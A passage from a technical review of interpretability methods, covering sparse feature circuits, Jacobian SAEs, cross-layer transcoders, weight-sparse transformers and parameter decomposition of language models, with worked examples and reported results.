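Ordinary SAE training ignores how features at one layer affect those at the next, so it does nothing to make the connections between them sparse. Several newer methods take these connections into account, either by penalising them or by training features to carry out a layer's computation. One method instead trains the network itself to have few connections.

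### Finding features first and links afterwards

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the two steps separate. They start with already trained SAEs for the attention layers, MLPs and residual stream of a language model, then look for the entries behind one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

For that choice, let *m* be log P("are") − log P("is"). The model reads "The teacher", and the researchers set one entry *a* to the value it takes on "The teachers". The resulting change in *m* is the entry's indirect effect:

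$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid do(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

This is an interchange intervention on a single entry. Running one for every entry would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from derivatives. If *m* rises by 0.3 per unit of *a*, and *a* is 2 units higher on the second input, the estimate is 0.6. The slope can change between the two values of *a*, so they average it over ten points in that range. They keep the entries whose average effect exceeds a threshold and select links in a similar way.

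To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, about 100 nodes preserved more than half of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, it took 500 nodes, compared with 50,000 neurons. The comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, which hold whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct. Each error term is a whole vector, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The test also leaves out the first third of each circuit, which depends on the particular words in the sentence.

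*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same approach and reports between about 10,700 and 31,100 entries with a nonzero score per example, so there are many entries to search. The network may use many of them, but training SAEs separately can also create extra links, as Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR*. Suppose a network passes a "plural noun" feature unchanged from one layer to the next. There is one link if both SAEs give the feature one entry, but there are five if the second SAE splits it into five entries for different sorts of noun, even though the feature hasn't changed.

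### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the input *x* of an MLP and one on its output *y*. Each SAE keeps its *k* largest coefficients for a token and sets the rest to zero. To get from the input coefficients *s*ₓ to the output coefficients *s*ᵧ, one decodes *s*ₓ, runs the MLP and encodes the result. The derivatives of this combined function measure the links:

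$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

If an element is 0.4, a small rise in input entry *j* raises output entry *i* by 0.4 times as much. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the Jacobian:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y})+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

With λ = 0, this is the same as training two ordinary SAEs. Each SAE has only *k* active entries, so at most *k*² elements of the Jacobian can be nonzero. Dividing by *k*² turns the sum into an average over those elements, so the penalty doesn't grow just because *k* is larger.

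In their work on features at different tokens, Song and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for the relations. Here, the two dictionaries and the network's weights determine the links. Training can therefore make the links sparser only by changing the features, and each link describes an effect that passes through the MLP.

Suppose two entries are active on each side, and separate training gives the derivatives in the first row below. We can replace the two output entries with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and adjust the decoder so the reconstruction stays the same. Each new output entry then depends on only one input entry.

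| Version | Derivatives of first output entry | Derivatives of second output entry | Sum of absolute values | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Sum and difference | 0.71, 0 | 0, 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Uniform shrinking | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, −0.35 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

With *k* = 2, the change lowers the penalty from 0.5λ to 0.35λ. Shrinking every derivative can lower it just as much, but each output entry still depends on both inputs. The output SAE could shrink the derivatives by making its coefficients smaller and its decoder directions longer. Farnik and colleagues prevent this method by keeping every decoder direction at length one.

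Computing the full Jacobian would be impractical. With 32,000 entries on each side, it has about a billion elements per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But with the usual *k* of 32, only 1,024 elements per token can be nonzero, and Farnik and colleagues derive a direct formula for them:

$$J_{\text{active}}=W^{\text{enc}}_{y}\,W_2\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;W_1\,W^{\text{dec}}_{x}$$

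From right to left, the MLP's first weight matrix multiplies the *k* active decoder directions. The slope of the nonlinearity at each hidden neuron scales the result, which is then multiplied by the second weight matrix and by the *k* active encoder directions. In one test, training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes and training a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added only about six minutes to the time for two.

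On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the Jacobians had far fewer large elements than those from ordinary SAEs. With λ at about 0.5 for the largest model, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Higher values made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. This matters because the Jacobian covers only what the SAEs encode, so an SAE could lower its penalty by leaving out the parts of the activations with the most complicated causes.

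Many of the strongest links were easy to interpret. In one, both entries are active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". Here the MLP seems to reinforce a feature that is already present rather than compute a new one.

### Whether the penalty creates the sparsity

One objection is that the training itself creates the sparsity the researchers report. A penalty on derivatives will shrink them in almost any network, so we learn little about this one from small derivatives alone. Farnik and colleagues ran several checks that partly answer this objection.

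They first checked whether the derivatives had merely shrunk, as in the last row of the table. Shrinking would reduce the largest elements along with the rest, whereas sparsity would leave a few large ones. The Jacobians did become slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was real sparsity.

They also ran the method on transformers whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much sparser for the trained networks, and the improvement over ordinary SAEs was also much larger. If the penalty could create sparse links in any network, it should have worked equally well on both, so this is good evidence that the method picks up something that networks learn. Interpretability scores are weaker evidence, because they can be about as high for SAEs trained on random networks. But the comparison with random networks concerns the Jacobian as a whole and doesn't show that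 the trained network relies on any particular link.

A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested larger ones by lowering input entries by 1, when a typical active value is 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the derivative closely predicted how much the output entry changed. Many of these pairs probably had almost no link to begin with. In a smaller model, about 2% of pairs had a derivative near zero even though the output changed a lot, usually because the change pushed an entry past the point where it switches off.

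Fillingham and colleagues independently tested the method on a tiny language model with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the links between two SAEs by importance, kept different numbers of the top-ranked ones, and measured how much the model's output changed. Across all four layers, Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better than ordinary ones. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They were also much worse in the first, although the scores there were very small and a badly chosen λ may be the cause. So a sparser Jacobian doesn't always mean that fewer links are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

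Fillingham and colleagues also propose the Staircase SAE. Each layer's dictionary contains all the entries from earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same entry. Across whole transformer blocks, this design scored 63% better than ordinary SAEs on sparsity relative to the number of possible links, but 29% worse in absolute terms. The two results differ because the larger dictionaries have many more possible links.

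### Features that replace a layer

A transcoder also ties features to computation. It is built like an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it can replace the MLP. Each feature therefore comes with two regularities: the encoder determines which inputs activate it, and the decoder determines what it adds to the residual stream.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of every later one. If *a*^ℓ′ lists the features that read from layer ℓ′, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

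$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and active features, but not links between features. The method therefore only partly learns features and their links together, because researchers still trace the links after training.

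When transcoder features replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases, all of which were cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This replacement is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds back the reconstruction errors, which restores the original MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effects of features on one another are linear.

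They draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. The link from node *s* to node *t* has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the total weight of the paths between them. For example, a feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.5 and the error terms contribute 1, the total input is 3, and a third of it has no explanation.

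For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku contains one path for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. These results support the separation into paths well, but the graph doesn't predict every result exactly.

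### What attribution graphs leave out

The error terms make the corrected version match the original output, but they don't explain anything. They have no incoming links, so tracing stops at them. On one test prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens and 39% from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. In a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

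Freezing attention also hides how the model finds the information it moves. When a model reads "Aunt" again after a story about visiting Aunt Sally, it predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information moved from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the text, but not the more interesting step, in which the model found that word because it came after "Aunt" earlier. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the model answers because something suppressed a feature such as "can't answer".

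Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with interventions on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the corrected version and the original model changed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The interventions in their case studies also kept attention frozen, so those tests can't reveal errors caused by treating attention as fixed.

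The sparsity penalty can produce the wrong circuit. Suppose feature P activates feature Q in the next layer, and Q drives a later output. A cross-layer transcoder can omit Q and let P write Q's contribution directly. That requires one active feature instead of two, so a penalty on active features tends to favour it. The transcoder's outputs still match the network's on ordinary inputs, but the resulting circuit gives the wrong prediction for an intervention that blocks Q. A LessWrong post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

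Other groups have since taken up the approach. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that handles images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator. Because small errors can add up over 16 layers and four generation steps, the paper compares the finished images for 512 prompts as well as each layer's output.

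### Training features on the network's output

One can also judge features by their effect on the network's final output, as Braun, Taylor and colleagues did in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and the loss measures how much the network's output probabilities change, using the KL divergence.

This can distinguish the two networks in the earlier example, which store "red" and "square" identically but use them differently. For the network that responds only to red squares, a single dictionary entry for that combination preserves the output perfectly and is active on a quarter of the inputs. The same dictionary would not preserve the output of the other network.

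The loss constrains how features affect the output but not how they affect one another, so an end-to-end SAE can keep only what matters for behaviour and still have dense links to the SAE at the next layer. Its features may also produce the right output through a pathway the network does not normally use, as can happen with swaps in a learned subspace.

### Training the network to have few connections

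In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) change the network instead of adding a dictionary. They train transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few positions in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

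The features are now neurons and other single positions in the network, and the links are the remaining weights. Training determines both at once, so this is a joint search. However, it produces a new network rather than an explanation of an existing one.

For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything else in the network at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model with the same general performance. When they instead fixed only the circuit's parts at their averages, performance was severely harmed, so the rest of the network couldn't do the task on its own.

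One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron in the first MLP is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

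Another circuit led to a testable prediction. The model classifies a list as nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, so the model should misclassify long nested lists as flat. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This result is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than its small size is, because sparse training is expected to produce small circuits whether or not anyone can predict how they handle new inputs.

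The objection about imposed sparsity is different here. The sparse network really does use these few connections, but a dense network may solve the same task differently. To investigate this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models and adjusted the sparse one to keep the mixtures' output close to the dense model's.

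In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the value for single ones, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both signals by hand, used small models, and call the results preliminary.

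A larger obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in smaller models, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

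*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of the dense models it uses for comparison. The same procedure could work on a dense network if researchers first found a better way to divide up its weights.

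## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

One can write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices in infinitely many ways. Researchers working on parameter decomposition look for a sum whose terms match separate parts of the network's computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call these parts mechanisms and represent each one by a parameter component, a vector with an entry for every weight in the network. They contend that a single vector holds a fact such as "the sky is blue" even when the network stores it in many neurons across several layers. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

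### Why weights rather than activations

A network's weights and nonlinearities carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. A transcoder describes a layer's computation with a new network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this replacement is usually much wider than the original layer, so it can produce the same outputs in ways the original can't. Parameter components stay within the original architecture, because any combination of them is a set of weights the network could have.

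Lucius Bushnaq has also argued that the features a network uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, in the earlier dictionary with entries for "red", "square" and "red and square", the "red" entry is zero on red squares. Even if the next layer uses all three features, their entries can't all be fully active on a red square, because they would add up to (2,2) instead of the actual activations, (1,1). The parts of a weight decomposition have to add up to the weights, not the activations, so this conflict doesn't arise.

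### A feature and its effect in one matrix

The simplest components are matrices of rank one, which have the form *UV*ᵀ. Applied to activations *x*, such a matrix gives

$$UV^{\top}x=(V\cdot x)\,U$$

*V*·*x* measures how strongly the activations point along *V*, and the matrix writes *U*, scaled by this number, to its output. *V* therefore defines a feature, and *U* describes how the layer responds to it, which is a regularity the feature obeys. Choosing a component determines both. A transcoder feature also has an input and an output direction, but they belong to the replacement model, not the original network.

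For example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the layer only ever receives multiples of (1,1) and (1,−1). On (1,1), the component that reads (1,1) gets the value 2 and writes (2,4), which is the whole output, while the other component reads 0. On (1,−1), the roles are reversed and the output is (2,−2). Each input needs one component. We could also split *W* into its two columns, but then every input would need both. If the layer instead received multiples of (1,0) and (0,1), the columns would be the better choice. The matrix alone therefore doesn't determine its components.

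### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues list four requirements for splitting a network into components. The components must add up to the network's weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each component should be simple, since otherwise the whole network would count as a single component. Finally, removing the components that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output.

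The last requirement excludes components that merely fit particular inputs. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, so its matrix is the identity, with one component for (1,0) and one for (0,1). For the input *d* = (0.71, 0.71), we can invent a component *dd*ᵀ that gives the right output by itself. To make the components sum to the identity again, we add −*dd*ᵀ and declare it unnecessary on every input. Now each of these three inputs appears to need only one component. But if we remove only −*dd*ᵀ while the layer processes (1,0), the invented component adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5).

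The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If some components account for one input and others account for another, the network should still process both inputs correctly when all of these components are on.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it estimates the importance of every component from gradients. It then adds up the *k* most important components and runs the network with the resulting weights, κ(*x*). (In the experiments, *k* is an average over a batch of inputs.) If θ stands for the original weights and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on for the components, training minimises

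$$\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta,\sum_c P_c\Big),\qquad D\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\qquad \sum_{c\ \mathrm{active}}\;\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p}$$

The left term makes the components add up to the weights, and the middle term makes the selected components reproduce the output. The right term penalises the singular values λ of each component's matrix in each layer *l*. Each nonzero singular value corresponds to one pair of input and output directions, so the penalty favours components that have low rank and span few layers. In some cases, the researchers also trained the hidden activations to match the original network's, because the components could otherwise reach the right output through a different computation.

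They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses a list of mostly zero numbers into fewer neurons and then rebuilds it, using ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Each column of *W* matters only when the corresponding number is nonzero, so the columns should be the components. Another network computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons, and a third does the same with the neurons spread over two layers. The method recovered the expected mechanisms with a small error, although the components in the compression networks were about 10% too short.

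The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would need 280 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses at a time, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

### Stochastic decomposition

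*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents because several that always act together may form one component. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but each of its subcomponents needs only 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition.

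Instead of choosing *k*, they train small auxiliary networks to predict the causal importance *g* of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). They then multiply the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

With *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.6. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The complete loss is

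$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sum}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{random}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c|^p$$

The first term again compares the sum of the pieces with the original weights. The next two measure how much the output changes when random masks are applied to the whole network or to one layer at a time. Without the last term, the auxiliary networks could avoid all errors by marking every piece as indispensable.

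For the compression networks, the table compares the subcomponents of *W* with its columns. A direction match of 1 means the subcomponent and column point the same way, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

| Network | Direction match | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers in 2 neurons | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 numbers in 10 neurons | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
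| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The identity matrix tests whether a method splits weights into more pieces than necessary. A larger transcoder could keep dividing this linear step into finer features. Stochastic decomposition had 20 subcomponents available for the smaller identity matrix and used two, matching the matrix's rank. Attribution-based decomposition failed on these networks. It also struggled when the neurons were spread over three layers, while stochastic decomposition succeeded.

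The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons is harder to interpret. Both methods split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. Attribution-based decomposition also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, while stochastic decomposition found 50 subcomponents that act together as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues had thought either answer was possible. They now prefer the single component and think the earlier result came from a badly chosen *k*. The stochastic decomposition matches the network's weights more closely, but they had no independently known answer for this matrix to check it against.

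The result also depended on β₃. When it was too low, several subcomponents responded to the same function. When it was too high, importances fell below 1, and the output matrix split into about one piece per function, much as with the older method. The 2026 paper attributes most of this splitting to an implementation choice that let masks fall slightly below zero.

### Adversarial decomposition

Random masks worked on toy networks but failed on language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone and then searched for the most damaging masks, they found some that made the output worse than random guessing.

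Random tests can easily miss such cases. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of zero on some input, but each still shifts an output by 1, half upwards and half downwards. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 2.9. An optimiser that keeps the 50 upward shifts and removes the rest shifts the output by 50.

Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts the values of *r* to make the output as wrong as possible. But an unrestricted optimiser would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, even mechanisms unused on a given input add a little noise, and the optimiser could line up all of this noise in one direction. The noise differs from input to input, while a real defect affects many inputs in the same way, so for evaluation the optimiser must use the same values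 of *r* for a whole batch of texts. During training, the values carry over from one batch to the next, and the optimiser updates them three times per batch.

The new loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The last term penalises Δ, the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The method treats Δ as removable on every input, so the loss rises if the network's behaviour depends on it.

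The frequency term favors splitting subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Some subcomponents, for example, served one purpose when *V*·*x* was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent doesn't lower the total importance, so the penalty on importance doesn't favor it. If the network needs a subcomponent *s* times, the frequency term is *s* · log₂(1 + *s*). A subcomponent that the network needs at 1,000 positions in a text adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two that it needs at 500 positions each add about 8,970 together.

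### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

The largest network that anyone has decomposed completely is a transformer with four blocks and 28 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on The Pile, a large collection of text and code. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices, and it used 9,972. The network needed an average of 205 of those 9,972 at each token, or about 2%.

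One experiment measured how well the network predicts text when only some subcomponents are on. The last column of the table shows how far into training the original network was when it predicted text equally well.

| What is on | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
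| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Turning off the unnecessary subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original network had reached after about an eighth of its training. The sparse description therefore misses much of what the network learned later.

The decomposition only partly met the fourth requirement. After 20 steps of optimisation against it, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because of the noise from superposition, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable. They haven't settled on how much is enough.

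Other checks were more favourable. When the number of available subcomponents ranged from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently here), while transcoders used nearly every extra entry. This is good evidence that the method doesn't keep splitting features just because more subcomponents are available.

The method also works on attention layers, which most transcoders don't cover. In the second block, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention, while removing most of the others hardly changed it.

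The worst-case test mattered most in the analysis of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" with all the others off. They found six, on two simple paths. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six on, the probability rises to 0.895. In the worst-case test, an optimiser chooses which of the other subcomponents to restore, and the probability falls below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever normally holds back the alternatives. A search that includes the worst-case test keeps 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability is then 0.443.

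### Decomposing only what matters for a task

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a method for decomposing only the part of a network used on chosen target data, such as code in one language. The method trains on both target data and general data. On the target data, a few subcomponents must reproduce the network's output while an optimiser removes Δ by varying amounts. On the general data, Δ is always fully on and can hold every mechanism that the target data doesn't require.

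Training on the general data too penalises subcomponents that interfere with other inputs. This prevents a problem like the one with the 2×2 matrix. If the layer received only multiples of (1,1), any matrix that turned (1,1) into (2,4) would work, whatever it did to (1,−1).

For three of the 100 functions in the toy network, the targeted method found exactly the three expected mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. On the four-block transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and obtained 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A network with only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS (KL divergence about 0.6) but not on other languages (2 or more).

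Their best evidence comes from a 12-block transformer with 85 million parameters, again not counting embeddings. The network correctly completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for these lines, some of them specific to one line. They picked two promising pairs and, within each pair, swapped what the subcomponents write while leaving what they read unchanged. The network then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its output hardly changed on most other text, including other places where it predicted "np" or "pd".

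Training had never rewarded this result. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't select the success from many attempts. The experiment directly tests the claim that *V* and *U* describe a feature and its effect. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case. A network may also store the same knowledge in several places, and Δ could contain the copies that the decomposition misses.

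### Settings and cost

Adversarial decomposition needs no *k*, but it has five loss weights and a second optimiser to adjust. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the weight on importance and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning. Too much weight on importance makes the decomposition collapse, and too little leaves too many subcomponents active. Researchers can compare the result with the expected mechanisms on a toy network, but on a language model they have to rely on measures such as sparsity and worst-case error, and it isn't obvious how much of one to give up for the other.

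The network that predicts the importances is also large. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, around 19 times as many as the 28 million it helps to explain. Training this predictor alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token. Targeted decomposition reduces the computation needed for a narrow question, but nobody has shown that a full decomposition is feasible for a model of practical size.

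The predictor's size also makes subcomponents harder to understand. The vectors *U* and *V* describe what a subcomponent does, but the predictor, a large network, determines when the subcomponent counts as necessary, and it can use the whole text, including later tokens. Researchers still have to find a short rule for when the language model needs each subcomponent, usually by looking at examples.

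### Whether the components are unique

If there is one correct decomposition, training from different random starting points should lead to it. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each vector from one run with the most similar vector from another. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Vectors | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Input directions *V* | 0.52 |
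| Output directions *U* | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents *UV*ᵀ | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the network's output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

These values are well above those for untrained subcomponents (0.13 for *V* and 0.01 for *UV*ᵀ), but far from 1. Some disagreement is harmless, because if a network always uses two subcomponents of a matrix together, another pair with the same sum would work equally well. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove this kind of difference, but the grouped components had a similarity of only 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result is inconclusive.

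The targeted runs were more consistent. Vigouroux and Sharkey found closely matching input directions from two random starts. When they decomposed the numpy and pandas lines separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. But runs on two short prompts have far fewer ways to disagree than runs on a whole language.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful, and they value faithfulness more than agreement between runs. That is reasonable if the goal is to edit a network, but less satisfactory if the goal is to show that the network contains a particular mechanism, because another run might divide the same weights differently.

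### Whether components are easier to understand

So far, the evidence doesn't show that people understand weight components better than the entries of activation dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with transcoder features, not with SAE entries. They asked a language model to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a feature from several that do. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the network's final output. Some subcomponents still seem to have several roles. For example, one on the path from "princess" to "her" responds to both women's names and scientific text.

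An editing test gave a similarly mixed result. The researchers made the network complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face, by changing what a single subcomponent writes. They had picked this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

The components also leave part of the algorithm unexplained. Each *UV*ᵀ describes a linear step, but many of these steps feed into the same neurons, where a nonlinear function combines their outputs. To trace these interactions, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients, which give the strength of a link on one input but not a rule that holds for other inputs. They point out that the resulting graph alone isn't enough to compute the network's output. Parameter decomposition therefore finds a feature together with its immediate effect, but researchers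 have to work out afterwards how the features combine.

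## Finding states together with the rule by which they change

For sequences of symbols, one definition gives both a set of states and the rule by which each state leads to the next. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that Crutchfield and Young introduced in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\text{past}_1\sim\text{past}_2\iff P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}_1)=P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}_2)\ \text{for every future}$$

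Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these groups of pasts causal states. They use "causal" in a very weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another without any intervention. "Predictive states" is a less misleading name.

The rule follows from the definition of a state. Suppose two pasts share a state and the next symbol is 1 after both. The original pasts give the same probability to 1, and to "1, then *F*" for any future *F*, so the two longer pasts give the same probability to *F* and also share a state. The current state and the next symbol therefore determine the next state, and the current state determines how likely each symbol is.

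### The golden-mean process

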